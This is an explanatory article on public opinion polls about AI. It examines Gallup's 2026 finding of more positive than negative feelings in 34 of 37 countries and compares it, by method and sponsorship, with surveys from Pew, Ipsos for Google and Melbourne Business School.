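# Gallup's 2026 poll finding more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries

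## How Gallup asked 37 countries about AI

In 2026 the American polling company Gallup asked people in 37 countries how they felt about artificial intelligence (AI), and in 34 of them more adults reported positive feelings than negative ones. The exceptions were the United States, Egypt and Palestine. Gallup published the results on 22 September in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026), and news reports such as Chalfant's *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (2026) led with the count of 34 countries. In that count, "more positive than negative" has a narrower meaning than it does in ordinary speech.

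### The survey and its partner

Gallup asked the AI questions in its World Poll, a recurring survey it created in 2005 that also covers subjects such as employment, access to food and well-being. Lau and Nugroho wrote in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that the 2026 World Poll would carry the questions in more than 140 countries, "in partnership with Microsoft". The 37 countries are the first batch. India, Australia and Malaysia are not yet included, according to *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (2026), an article on the French technology site Begeek. Gallup interviewed about 1,000 people in each country between April and July 2026, according to the same article.

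Microsoft sells AI products, so its role in the survey matters, but public descriptions of that role give little detail. Lau and Nugroho present the company as a partner. Begeek describes Gallup as running the survey for Microsoft, which would make Microsoft a client, while Gil (2026), in *Americans Are a Lot More Worried About AI*, describes the two as conducting it together. Lau and Nugroho do not say who paid or whether Microsoft had any say in the wording, though they consistently attribute the design of the questions to Gallup. Microsoft's commercial interest is a reason to examine the questions closely, but it is not by itself evidence that they are biased.

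Gallup says it generally conducts the World Poll by telephone or in person. Where telephones cover at least 80% of the population, or where telephone polls are customary, interviewers call random numbers or numbers from a national list. This is the usual method in the United States, Canada and Western Europe. In nearly all of Asia, the Middle East and Africa, and in much of Latin America, interviewers visit people's homes. Gallup first picks clusters of households at random, and the interviewer follows a random route to choose homes within each cluster. The interviewer tries each home up to three times and selects one resident by a rule such as who had the most recent birthday. A telephone interview takes about half an hour and a visit about an hour, and both cover many subjects besides AI. "Adults" in the results means residents aged 15 and older.

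Both methods use a live interviewer, so they differ less than a telephone poll and a web form would. But the countries Gallup polled by telephone are mostly rich, and they are roughly the same as the more worried Western countries. The difference in method could in principle explain some of the difference between countries.

The World Poll mostly uses probability samples, meaning that Gallup draws respondents at random from the whole population. The main exceptions are places too dangerous for interviewers and some thinly populated islands, which Gallup leaves out. Opt-in panels, which anyone may join, can be of much lower quality. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) gives the example of an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, put the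 same question to its own randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed. Gallup also weights its samples to match each country's known make-up, counting answers from underrepresented groups more heavily. The AI survey's sampling is therefore fairly sound, and its questions are more open to dispute.

### Testing the questions

Before the fieldwork, Gallup tested its draft questions on 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom in November and December 2025. In these cognitive interviews, participants answered a draft question, and a local interviewer then explored how they understood it, what came to mind and how they arrived at their answer. Gallup included people who did not use AI. Interviewing 48 people, about a dozen per country on average, can reveal that a question is confusing or misses something people want to express, but the sample is far too small to show how common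 any view is. None of the interviews took place in the three countries where the poll later found more negative than positive feelings.

The term itself caused some of the trouble. When interviewers asked, without prompting, what AI meant, participants mostly talked about chatbots. They often left out search tools, smart home devices and the predictive systems that businesses use, and some in South Africa used "ChatGPT" as a name for AI in general. Gallup then tried an abstract definition about computers doing "things that usually require human thinking", but Lau and Nugroho report that it confused participants more than it helped them.

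### The questionnaire

Gallup defined AI through examples. Its definition mentions the most common uses (writing text, creating images, audio and video, answering questions) and names tools, which vary by country so that people will recognise them. Respondents who have just heard that list will be thinking of generative AI, which produces text or pictures on request. Their answers are therefore weak evidence of how they feel about other kinds of AI, such as face recognition or software that screens loan applications.

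Gallup asked respondents whether they had heard of AI tools, and put its questions on use and attitudes only to those who had. Gil reported that a median of 81% of adults across the 37 countries were aware of AI, but the figure ranged from 96% in Singapore to 12% in Malawi, so this screening excluded hardly anyone in Singapore and most of the sample in Malawi. All the results on feelings, expectations and trust describe only adults who were aware of AI.

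These respondents report how often they use AI. In the test interviews, the top category, "daily", grouped people who use AI once a day with people who use it many times a day. The two groups differed strongly in their habits and in their feelings about AI, so Gallup separated them on the final scale. The first results use coarser categories. *Опрос Gallup показал разрыв между массовым использованием ИИ и страхом* (Antipov, 2026), a report on a Russian security news site, lists daily, weekly, less often and never. Gallup told Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, that daily users are employed people who use AI every day, for work or for personal reasons, and people without a job who use it every day.

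The median share of adults who had ever used AI was 43%. (Gault gives this as the share of daily users, which does not fit the other reports, since Antipov puts average daily use at 29% in seven wealthy Western countries and 17% in the other 30.) Compared with the 81% who were aware of AI, the 43% figure suggests that close to half of the AI-aware adults had never used the tools they were giving opinions about. Gallup had considered this problem in advance. Lau and Nugroho found that many nonusers in the test interviews gave reasoned answers, including one in India who explained that AI tools improve as they receive more training data. They called this encouraging but wanted to see how well nonusers understood the questions in the real survey before drawing a firm conclusion.

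The question about feelings changed considerably between the draft and the final version. The draft asked people whether, when they thought about the future, AI made them feel "more hopeful or more worried". This forced comparison makes people who feel both decide which feeling is stronger. Pew uses the same format when it asks Americans whether they are more concerned than excited about AI or more excited than concerned, but it also offers a middle answer, which 37% chose in the 2026 survey that Roser cites.

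The wording of Gallup's draft question offered no such option, and participants objected. They said more in response to it than to other general questions about AI, and much of what they said fitted neither answer. A woman in India described herself as "70% hopeful and 30% worried". A man in South Africa was proud of ChatGPT, which he called the fifteenth employee of his company, but he was uneasy about jobs in his country and afraid that a system that knows people's weaknesses would end up killing them. A participant in the United Kingdom had little personal worry but was concerned about jobs, especially for people early in their careers. Another, in India, thought AI might become better but found it dangerous for now.

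So Gallup dropped the comparison and asked a separate yes-or-no question about each feeling, such as "happy", "sad" and "worried". The woman in India and the man in South Africa can now answer yes to as many as they like. The change helps the other two participants less, because a yes to "worried" doesn't show whether people are worried for themselves or for others, or whether they are worried about AI as it is or as it may become. It also doesn't show how strong the feeling is.

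There appears to be no public list of all the emotions, or of which ones Gallup counts as positive. Lau and Nugroho give only happy, sad and worried as examples. Press reports add curiosity, and Antipov writes that people reported it most often, while worry was the most common unpleasant feeling. The reports seem to count curiosity as positive, which is open to dispute because people can be curious about something they dread. Translation may also affect the results, since Gallup interviews people in their own language and a word such as "worried" may be milder in one language than in another.

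Gallup also asked people separately whether AI will improve their own daily life and whether it will mostly help their country. These questions recover some of what the yes/no items lose, because they let respondents distinguish between themselves and others, as the British participant wanted to do. They also cover the future rather than present feelings.

Gallup measured only one kind of trust in AI, whether people trust it to provide accurate information. The figure quoted in news reports combines those who trust it "completely" with those who trust it "a lot". The Gallup scientist who published the results told Gault that trust can also mean believing AI is safe, fair or protective of privacy. Someone who relies on a chatbot for facts but expects its maker to misuse personal data would therefore count as trusting.

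### From answers to a country's result

Singapore can serve as an example. If Gallup interviewed 1,000 people there, the 96% who had heard of AI come to 960, and these 960 answered the questions about feelings. The positive share is the percentage of them who said yes to at least one positive emotion. Begeek reports 89% for Singapore, which would be about 854 people. The negative share is the percentage who said yes to at least one negative emotion. Suppose, purely for illustration, that it was 40%, or 384 people. Since 89 is larger than 40, Singapore goes down as a country where positive feelings outweigh negative ones. (In practice Gallup applies its weights before it works out the percentages.)

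The two groups in this example total 1,238, but only 960 people answered. At least 278 people must therefore have reported both positive and negative feelings and been counted in both groups.

The same thing happened in the real survey. Antipov gives the median positive share across the 37 countries as 72% and the median negative share as 41%. Each median is the share in the middle country, the nineteenth of 37 when they are ranked, so Malta counts as much as China. If nobody had reported both kinds of feeling, the two shares could not add up to more than 100% in any country, and neither could the two medians. The medians add up to 113%, so in at least one country about 13% or more of AI-aware adults must have had both positive and negative feelings.

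Press reports suggest that Gallup counted a country among the 34 if the share of people reporting at least one positive emotion about AI was larger than the share reporting at least one negative emotion, though the reports do not state the rule or mention a minimum lead. If so, a country with 90% positive and 20% negative counts the same as one with 52% and 51%. With about 1,000 interviews, each share has a margin of error of roughly three percentage points before weighting, and a larger one where fewer people had heard of AI, so a lead of a point or two could be chance. The number of emotions listed on each side also matters, because adding an emotion can raise that side's share but never lower it. Without the full list, nobody outside Gallup can check whether the two sides had the same number of emotions.

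## The case that most of the world feels positively about AI

The median was 72% for positive feelings and 41% for negative feelings, which suggests that positive feelings lead by much more than a point or two in many of the 34 countries. The 31-point gap isn't any particular country's lead, because the two medians may come from different countries. The 41% median also means that in at least 19 of the 37 countries, 59% or more of AI-aware adults reported no negative emotion about AI, not even worry. This is probably the best evidence for the optimistic reading.

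Gallup summarizes the results as "AI optimism outweighs concern" across the 37 countries in *Artificial Intelligence*, a web page that collects its research on the subject. Jon Clifton of Gallup and Teresa Hutson of Microsoft discussed the survey at the UN General Assembly in September in *Why the world is more optimistic about AI than the US* (2026), an interview with GZERO Media, a news company that covers world politics. As the title suggests, the optimistic reading treats the United States as the exception. Chalfant also contrasts Washington's talk of AI doom with a more nuanced mood elsewhere. If this is right, the American debate gives a misleading impression of how people in other countries feel.

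### Feelings and expectations

The share of respondents who felt positively about AI was highest in China (90%), Singapore (89%) and Kenya (87%). These countries differ in income, politics and region, so optimism about AI is not limited to poor countries or one region.

Positive feelings can be mild. If curiosity, the most common emotion, was the only positive one many people reported, the 72% would be evidence that people are interested in AI, but not that they welcome it. Gallup avoided this problem in its questions about the future by asking directly about benefits. Chalfant reports that in 25 of the 37 countries, a majority of AI-aware adults expected AI to improve their daily lives, and in 18, a majority expected it to have a positive impact on their country.

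The 25 and the 18 are lower than 34 partly because they include only countries where more than half of AI-aware adults expect a benefit, whereas any lead of positive over negative feelings puts a country among the 34. If 45% of a country's AI-aware adults expected AI to help the nation, 25% expected harm and 30% were unsure, there would be no majority, though optimists would easily outnumber pessimists. So the 19 countries without a majority expecting a national benefit are not necessarily pessimistic. Antipov reports that only 36% in the United States thought AI would mostly help the country, which is further from a majority than the 45% in this example.

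Most AI-aware adults expect AI to improve daily life in 25 of the 37 countries, but most expect it to help their country in only 18. The majority threshold doesn't explain the drop, because it is the same for both questions. In at least seven countries, a majority expects AI to improve daily life but no majority expects it to help the country. This limits the optimistic reading. The British participant in Gallup's test interviews who worried mainly for others may be typical of many respondents.

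### Awareness, use and trust

Gallup describes people's engagement with AI as an "adoption ladder" that runs from hearing of AI to trying it to using it often. The medians are 81% for awareness and 43% for ever having used AI, but countries vary widely. Antipov reports that in Singapore 96% of adults had heard of AI, 79% had tried it and 46% used it every day, while in Malawi the figures were 12%, 3% and 1%. Among adults who had heard of AI, about four in five Singaporeans had tried it, compared with one in four Malawians.

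According to Gault, positive feelings were generally more common in countries where more people had adopted AI. This gives some reason to expect feelings to improve as use spreads, but it compares different countries at one moment, and countries that use AI a lot differ from the others in many other ways. The Western countries where people are worried about AI don't fit this pattern well, since their daily use is above average.

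Far fewer people strongly trust AI to provide accurate information than feel positive about it. In the median country, 36% of respondents had this strong trust, and Antipov reports majorities in only four countries: Israel, Vietnam, China and Nigeria. Majorities in 25 countries expected AI to improve their daily lives, so in at least 21 countries most AI-aware adults expected this benefit but most did not strongly trust AI's accuracy.

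Gallup's explanation for positive feelings alongside low trust, which Gault quotes, is that people can see potential in AI while being unsure whether they can rely on its information. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft a letter or plan meals can judge the result without trusting the chatbot on facts. The doubts also have a basis, because, as Antipov points out, AI models sometimes present invented facts and references in a confident tone. Respondents who know this and still expect AI to help them seem better informed than those who believe all of its output. Low trust could also mean that the positive feelings are shallow, though that would make it harder to explain why so many people expect a practical benefit.

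### Google's survey of 21 countries

Google commissioned the second large survey behind the optimistic reading. Ipsos (2026), a French polling company, interviewed about 21,000 adults online in 21 countries in September and October 2025, about half a year before Gallup's fieldwork began. It asked whether they were more excited about AI's possibilities or more concerned about its risks. On average across the countries, 53% said they were excited or mostly excited but somewhat concerned, and 46% said they were concerned or mostly concerned but somewhat excited. Google's *From experimental to essential* (2026) presents this as more than half of the public being more excited than concerned "globally".

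The Ipsos result is useful support because Ipsos, unlike Gallup, made respondents pick a side. On average, slightly more of them picked excitement.

In the full results from Ipsos (2026), though, each side led in the same number of countries. The excited side was ahead in ten: Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates, India, Mexico, South Korea, South Africa, Brazil, Argentina, Poland and Singapore. The concerned side was ahead in another ten: the United States, Canada, France, Ireland, Japan, the United Kingdom, Spain, Belgium, Germany and Australia. Italy was evenly split. The average favours excitement because the excited countries lean further to their side than most of the concerned ones do. In Nigeria, 80% were on the excited side, compared with 33% in the United States.

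Some of the ten concerned countries are closer calls than others. Ipsos estimates an uncertainty of about five percentage points for each country outside the United States. In the United Kingdom, Spain, Belgium, Germany and Australia, the excited side had between 45% and 47%, so either side could actually be ahead. In each of the ten excited countries, the excited side had at least 56%. Excitement was therefore clearly ahead in ten countries and concern in five, while six were too close to call.

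The Ipsos result is much weaker than Gallup's 34 to 3, partly because the two polls covered different countries. Eleven of Ipsos's 21 countries are Western: eight in Europe, plus the United States, Canada and Australia. Only seven of Gallup's 37 are among the rich Western countries where worry is highest.

Ipsos's samples are also weaker than Gallup's. Ipsos used a randomly recruited panel in the United States, but elsewhere it relied on online panels and "river" sampling, which recruits people as they visit websites. This misses people who are offline, and probably many who go online only occasionally. The problem should be small in Singapore, where 72% of Ipsos's respondents had used AI in the previous twelve months, close to the 79% in Gallup's survey who had ever used it. In Nigeria, 88% of Ipsos's respondents had used AI in the previous year, compared with 54% in the United States. That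 88% is hard to believe for Nigerians as a whole. The 80% who were excited are better understood as 80% of Nigerians who are online and answer web surveys. The same caution applies, to a lesser degree, to India.

Some of the other answers support the optimistic reading better than the headline does. Ipsos asked what impact AI was currently having on "the way we accomplish everyday tasks". Positive answers outnumbered negative ones by more than two to one in all 21 countries. Even in the United States, the split was 49% to 19%. Many Americans evidently find AI helpful today but are still more concerned than excited about it. This fits Gallup's finding that expectations are more widely positive for daily life than for the country.

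Ipsos also asked how interested people were in learning about AI, which is close to asking about curiosity. On average, 77% were very or somewhat interested, and even in Japan, the least interested country, half were. But 64% of Americans were interested, and 66% were more concerned than excited. Interest in AI is therefore a poor sign of approval, which is a reason not to give too much weight to the curiosity that Gallup counts as positive.

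The difference between the two surveys' trust figures partly reflects which answers they count. Ipsos found that an average of 62% trusted AI to give accurate information, far above Gallup's median of 36%. But most of Ipsos's 62% trusted it "a fair amount", and only 16% trusted it "a great deal". In Singapore, for example, 15% trusted AI a great deal and 62% a fair amount. Gallup's figure covers only people who trust AI completely or a lot, so the remainder includes people with moderate trust as well as those who distrust it.

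### Does it matter that AI companies were involved?

Ipsos did its survey for Google, and Gallup did its survey with Microsoft, though it is not clear who paid. Both companies sell AI, so a sceptic could reasonably suspect that they would get the answers they wanted.

A sponsor has little control over what a respondent in Kenya tells an interviewer, but it can strongly influence which subjects the survey covers, how the questions define AI, which answers people can choose from, and which results the public hears about first. In Gallup's poll, the most sensitive of these choices is the list of emotions.

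Some questions in Google's survey appear to favor its sponsor. One asked people whether they already use AI a lot, are open to using it more but "would like to be more confident about how to use it", or are not open to using it more even if they grew more confident. The wording implies that people hold back because they lack confidence, and no answer fits someone who would use AI more if it were more private or more accurate. Another question, as Ipsos describes it, asked people to choose between advances in science through AI innovation and regulation to protect the industries that AI may affect. Respondents chose innovation by 58% to 41%. Those who want regulation for safety could not express that view, so the result is weak evidence about support for regulation in general.

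Ipsos and Google also present the results differently. Under the heading "Uncertain impact on work", Ipsos's release reports an even split between people who thought AI would create jobs and help workers and people who thought it would eliminate jobs and hurt them. Neither account is false. Google reports the even split too but, as one would expect of a company, begins with the better news of rising optimism and the 66% who thought workers were likely to benefit from AI.

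Ipsos published the exact wording of its questions and the results for every country, so anyone can see that the 53% average comes from an even split between countries. Gallup has better samples but has been less open about its list of emotions.

Microsoft was a partner in both the survey and the programme that presented it. The interview with Clifton and Hutson belongs to a series called Global Stage, which GZERO Media's event page, *Global Stage AI for Good Summit*, describes as a partnership between GZERO and Microsoft. The partnership doesn't affect the survey's numbers, but it is a reason to give the interview little weight as independent confirmation.

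There are reasons to doubt that Microsoft's interest distorted Gallup's results. Lau and Nugroho published an account of the question testing, including the switch to separate yes/no items, while the fieldwork was still under way. Gallup was therefore publicly committed to that format before it announced any results, and could not have chosen it afterwards to give a rosier picture. The same tests also showed that an abstract definition of AI confused people, which is an innocent reason for defining it through everyday uses.

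The poll also includes results that a company like Microsoft would not want. Gallup found more negative than positive feelings about AI in the United States, Microsoft's home country, and the figures for trust were low. Elsewhere, Gallup reports that seven in ten Americans oppose building an AI data centre in their local area, which suggests that Gallup does not avoid bad news about AI.

The American result also agrees with other polls. Roser compared five surveys that asked Americans about AI in different ways, and all five found more negative than positive views. Gallup's method can evidently detect negative opinion, which rules out a large bias towards positive answers. A small bias is still possible, because American opinion is so negative that questions tilted by a few points would not have changed the outcome there. The same tilt could have changed the outcome in a country where the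 two sides were close.

Research that AI companies did not run is a better check. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that 68% of people surveyed in 47 countries were optimistic about AI and 61% were worried. KPMG, which advises businesses on AI, was a partner in the survey, so the research is not free of commercial interest. Optimism leads by 7 points in that survey, compared with a 31-point gap between Gallup's medians. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly review by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, draws on several surveys to conclude that majorities in most countries think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, though nervousness is growing. Both sources support Gallup's finding that positive feelings are more common, but they give less support for the size of the gap.

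Canada, Ireland and the United Kingdom were in both company-backed surveys. All three are among Gallup's 34 positive countries, yet in Ipsos's survey for Google the concerned side was ahead in each, though only narrowly in the United Kingdom. Google and Microsoft both sell AI and presumably would both have preferred more positive results, so commercial interest can't easily explain why the surveys disagree about these countries. The samples and dates differed, but so did the questions. Someone who is both curious and worried counts on both sides in Gallup's survey but on only one in Ipsos's.

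## The case that the world is more concerned than excited, or feels both

The Pew Research Center's surveys on AI offer a middle answer for people who feel both concerned and excited. Two readings of world opinion rest largely on Pew's results, and both compete with the optimistic one. The first is that the world is more concerned than excited, because many more people lean towards concern. The second is that most people are ambivalent, and the main evidence for this is how many choose the middle answer.

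### Pew's question and the 2025 survey

Pew asks how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life makes you feel". Respondents can say they are more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. In the American version, which Pew Research Center (2026) published with its results, the order of the first two answers varies between respondents, so neither benefits from always coming first, while the third always comes last.

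Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* covers 25 countries. Pew interviewed 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April 2025, and 5,023 Americans in June. Across the countries, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited about AI, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited than concerned. Pew summarized the results by saying that people are "on balance" more concerned than excited.

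Excluding the middle group, concern led by about two to one. No more than three in ten adults in any country said they were mainly excited. That includes Kenya, which was among Gallup's most positive countries about a year later, and Nigeria, where a large majority leaned towards excitement in Google's survey.

Concern varied much more than excitement did. About half of adults were mainly concerned in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece, compared with 16% in South Korea.

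Pew and Gallup use similar methods, so poor sampling can't easily explain why their results look so different. Pew telephoned people in 13 countries, all high-income, and interviewed people face to face in ten others, nearly all middle-income. In Australia and the United States it used randomly recruited panels. Telephone interviews might make rich countries look more negative than they are, but the interview method is evidently not the main reason why countries differ. South Korea, where Pew used the telephone, had the least concern of all 25 countries, while Brazil, where it interviewed people in person, was among the most concerned.

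Some press coverage overstated the results. Tangermann, in *Désabusé et Méfiant*, wrote that much of the rest of the world was "growing deeply concerned". The medians came from a single round of interviews, so they could not show that concern was growing. Pew's question also doesn't measure how deep the concern is, so a person who is slightly more concerned than excited gives the same answer as one who is terrified.

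### The 37-country survey of 2026

Pew published a larger survey on 17 September 2026, five days before Gallup released its own. In *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, Lippert (2026) describes "a mix of concern and excitement" about AI, along with pessimism about jobs and economic inequality. Pew therefore describes more mixed feelings than its headline suggests.

Pew surveyed more than 50,000 people between February and June 2026, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). Gallup conducted its survey from April to July, so a change of mood between the two surveys probably doesn't explain their different results. Both cover 37 countries, but Pew's list includes some, such as Australia and Malaysia, that are missing from Gallup's first results.

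TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026) reports that the median share of people who were more concerned than excited was 37%, and the median share who felt both equally was 41%. *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), from the Russian news agency АПН, lists the most concerned countries as Australia (53%), the United States and Brazil (both 52%) and Canada (50%). More people were mainly concerned than mainly excited, but if those are the four highest figures, the mainly concerned were a majority in only three of the 37 countries.

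News reports differ on where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned. TechSpot says this was true only in Israel. АПН lists five countries and gives the excited share in each: Israel (29%), Ghana (27%), Nigeria (25%), South Korea (21%) and Bangladesh (10%). АПН's list seems more plausible for South Korea at least, given how few South Koreans were mainly concerned in 2025. Some leads may be so small that TechSpot or Pew treated them as ties. Either way, concern was ahead or level in at least 32 of the 37 countries.

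This is nearly the opposite of Gallup's result, in which positive feelings were ahead in 34 of 37 countries. Canada is one of those 34, yet half of Canadians told Pew they were more concerned than excited. Singapore, one of Gallup's most positive countries, is on neither list of countries where Pew found excitement ahead.

A lead for excitement or concern can mean little when few people lean either way. If the 10% of Bangladeshis who were mainly excited outnumbered the mainly concerned, at least 80% either felt both equally or gave no answer. Calling Bangladesh an excited country on this evidence would be misleading, as would calling a country worried because 20% leaned towards concern and 15% towards excitement.

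The median for concern rose from 34% in 2025 to 37% in 2026, but at least 12 of the 37 countries were new, so the difference doesn't measure change. Comparisons within countries are better evidence. Pew claims only "growing concern in some places". Horváth (2026) reports in *Nálunk is nőtt az AI miatt aggódók aránya*, an article on the Hungarian news site 444, that Hungary is one of these places and that concern is rising among young people in many countries. АПН names Poland, Sweden, Brazil, Japan and Australia as the places where the rise among young people is most noticeable.

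Young people had been more enthusiastic than older people. In 2025, older adults were more likely than younger ones to be mainly concerned in 18 of the 25 countries. In Israel, 46% of adults under 35 were mainly excited, compared with 15% of those aged 50 and over. Older people still express concern more often, but the two age groups seem to be converging, which would make worry less likely to fade as younger generations replace older ones.

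### Jobs and inequality

Pew's headline comes from a different question, about whether AI will lead to more or fewer jobs in the respondent's country over the next 20 years. A median of 46% expected fewer jobs, 9% more jobs and 13% not much difference, while 25% were not sure. TechSpot reports that the pessimists led in 34 of 37 countries, by coincidence the same count Gallup reported for positive feelings.

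In two of the three exceptions, Thailand and the Philippines, "not sure" was a more common answer than "fewer jobs". In the third, Nigeria, 27% expected more jobs and 26% expected fewer, a difference too small to be meaningful. So in 36 countries more people expected AI to reduce jobs than to increase them, and in Nigeria opinion was about evenly divided. This result is more one-sided than the result of Pew's question about concern and excitement.

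Pessimism was highest in Australia and South Korea, where 76% expected fewer jobs, followed by the United States (71%), Greece (68%), Canada and the United Kingdom (both 61%) and France (60%).

АПН reports that in all 37 countries, more people also thought AI would widen the gap between rich and poor than thought it would narrow it. South Korea (54%) and Australia (52%) again had the highest shares expecting a wider gap, ahead of the United States (46%), Greece (42%) and Canada (41%). In most countries no more than 10% expected the gap to shrink, and the highest share was 24%, in Pakistan. But South Korea and Australia were the only countries where a majority expected a wider gap. In the other 35, at least half of respondents expected a smaller gap or no change, or didn't know.

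These are the strongest results for the view that the world is pessimistic about AI, but they concern what people expect rather than how they feel. South Koreans, for example, are the most likely to expect a wider gap between rich and poor, and tie with Australians as the most likely to expect fewer jobs. Yet in 2025 they were the least likely to be mainly concerned about AI, and in 2026, according to АПН, more of them were excited than concerned. Perhaps they expect benefits that outweigh the lost jobs, or find job losses less threatening because their country's workforce is shrinking. People can be excited about AI even if they expect it to eliminate jobs, so Pew's finding on jobs doesn't contradict Gallup's finding on feelings.

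It does seem at odds with the majorities in 18 of the countries Gallup polled that expected AI to help their nation. If opinion there resembles opinion in the countries Pew surveyed, many of these people presumably expect AI to reduce jobs but help the country in other ways, such as through better medicine or cheaper services.

### High-income and middle-income countries

Pew titled one chapter of its report "Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries". *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports that people in high-income countries are also more likely to expect job losses than people in middle-income countries. Brazil is a clear exception, as a middle-income country with as much concern as the United States.

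Pew's data don't show that people in poorer countries are optimistic about AI and jobs. Nigeria was the only country where optimists outnumbered pessimists, and even there only 27% expected more jobs. The rest of the gap between poorer and richer countries appears to come largely from uncertainty. TechSpot reports that in many middle-income countries, richer and more educated people are more likely to expect job losses, in large part because poorer and less educated people are more often unsure. People who have heard a lot about AI are also more likely to be pessimistic about jobs.

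The same process could explain part of the gap between countries. In 2025, about half of adults in Japan, Germany, France and the United States had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with 14% in India and 12% in Kenya. If people move from "not sure" to "fewer jobs" as they learn more about AI, opinion in middle-income countries may become more pessimistic. This is a guess based on differences between groups at one point in time, and Pew would need to follow the same countries for several years to test it. It contradicts the expectation that attitudes will improve as AI spreads.

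Another international poll found the opposite pattern on jobs, with concern about losses from AI highest in emerging economies, according to The Express Tribune's *AI job fears vary across regions*. The Philippines led with a net score of +61, followed by India at +40 and Indonesia at +36. (A net score is normally the share who are concerned minus the share who are not.) Sweden, Norway and Denmark all scored below −40. Net scores averaged +7 in low-income economies, 0 in middle-income economies and −20 in high-income economies.

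The conflict is particularly sharp in the Philippines. A net score of +61 means at least 61% of Filipinos are concerned about job losses, but in Pew's survey fewer than half can have expected fewer jobs, because a larger group was not sure. Both results could be accurate. Pew asks for a 20-year forecast for the whole country, and people may worry about losing work without being confident that AI will reduce the total number of jobs. A Filipino call-centre worker with no savings has more reason to worry about a moderate risk than a Swede who expects heavy job losses but can rely on unemployment benefits. The Express Tribune's article supports this explanation by linking fear of AI to financial insecurity.

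Other surveys of general attitudes to AI, as opposed to views on jobs, mostly match Pew's finding that richer countries are warier. Public First, a research company, polled several countries in June 2026, and GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports that people in advanced economies were generally the most pessimistic, with especially acute fears about AI replacing white-collar and entry-level jobs. Across the poll, people also commonly feared misuse by bad actors and the loss of human control over advanced AI, and many described scenarios in which AI "takes control". None of these fears is about chatbots, the kind of AI that Gallup's definition brings to mind.

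### The case that most people feel both

The same Pew data can also support the view that the world is ambivalent. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *Concern and excitement about AI*, report that in 15 of the 25 countries surveyed in 2025, the largest group was equally concerned and excited. The "more excited" group was not the largest in any country, so the "more concerned" group was the largest in at most ten. In 2026 the median share who felt equally concerned and excited was again higher than the median share who were more concerned. Summarising the 2026 survey, Horváth writes that people around the world are following the spread of AI with both enthusiasm and worry.

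The interpretation depends largely on how one counts people who feel both equally. In June 2026, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited, 37% felt both equally and 9% were more excited. So 89% were at least as concerned as excited, which sounds like overwhelming worry, but 46% were at least as excited as concerned, even though the US is one of the most worried countries in the world. Both figures are correct, so a headline that quotes only one of them is misleading.

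"Equally concerned and excited" is an imperfect measure of ambivalence, though. People without strong feelings about AI may choose it because it is the closest thing to a neutral answer. But many people who say they are more concerned than excited are probably somewhat excited too, and Pew doesn't count them as ambivalent. The true share of people with mixed feelings could therefore be lower or higher than Pew's median of 41%.

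Melbourne Business School's 47-country study surveyed more than 48,000 people through online panels between November 2024 and January 2025, and asked about optimism and worry separately. It found that 68% were optimistic and 61% were worried, so between 29% and 61% must have been both. This is firmer evidence of mixed feelings than Gallup's medians provide.

Still, that range shows only that at least a large minority of people feel both, not whether most do. The researchers who hold the individual answers could settle this by reporting how many people gave both.

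The Melbourne study also found that 39% of people in advanced economies trusted AI, compared with 57% in emerging ones. This fits Pew's finding that rich countries are more concerned. Part of the gap may come from the study's online panels, which have the same weakness in emerging economies as Google's survey panels. Pew's face-to-face interviews avoid most of this problem, so its evidence for a gap between richer and poorer countries is more convincing.

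Ipsos (2026) describes a "tension" in public attitudes in its AI Monitor, a yearly international survey separate from the one it did for Google. People with higher incomes were the least nervous about AI, the most positive and the most likely to use it. But at every income level, more than one in three were concerned that AI would replace their job within five years. Fewer than half of respondents worldwide were optimistic that AI would improve their health, their country's economy or its job market. Many people who like AI must have specific doubts about what it will do.

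The Monitor found that richer individuals are less nervous about AI, even though Pew found more concern in richer countries. A pattern across countries may not hold for individuals, so Pew's comparison alone doesn't show that money makes people worry.

Ipsos connects the tension partly to trust in government. In the previous year's Monitor, it compared nervousness in each country with trust in the government to regulate AI responsibly, and it now describes the United States as an outlier with low trust and high nervousness. Pew similarly found in its 2025 survey that people who were more enthusiastic about AI were generally more likely to trust their own country to regulate it. That trust ranged from 89% in India to 22% in Greece, where about half of adults were mainly concerned about AI.

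Such a connection could run either way, since enthusiasm about AI may also make people more relaxed about its regulation. But it suggests one way people can be both excited and concerned without contradicting themselves. They may welcome what the technology can do but distrust those who will control it. In the 2026 survey, the target of this distrust differed by country. People in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem trusted China more than the United States or the European Union to regulate AI.

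### The main surveys compared

The table lists the surveys that asked similar questions about feelings. Percentages from different rows are not directly comparable because the surveys offered different answer choices.

| Survey and fieldwork | Question format | Sample | Countries | Headline result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gallup with Microsoft, April–July 2026 | Separate yes/no items for each emotion | About 1,000 people per country, by telephone or in person; only AI-aware adults answered | 37 | Medians of 72% positive and 41% negative; positive ahead in 34 countries |
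| Pew, February–June 2026 | Comparison with "equally" as a middle answer | More than 50,000 people | 37 | Medians of 37% more concerned and 41% equally concerned and excited |
| Pew, January–June 2025 | Comparison with "equally" as a middle answer | 28,333 people outside the US, mostly by telephone or in person, and 5,023 in the US | 25 | Medians of 34% more concerned, 42% equally and 16% more excited |
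| Ipsos for Google, September–October 2025 | Forced comparison without a middle answer | About 21,000 people online, mostly from opt-in sources | 21 | Averages of 53% on the excited side and 46% on the concerned side |
| Melbourne Business School with KPMG, November 2024–January 2025 | Separate questions about each feeling | More than 48,000 people from online panels | 47 | 68% optimistic and 61% worried |

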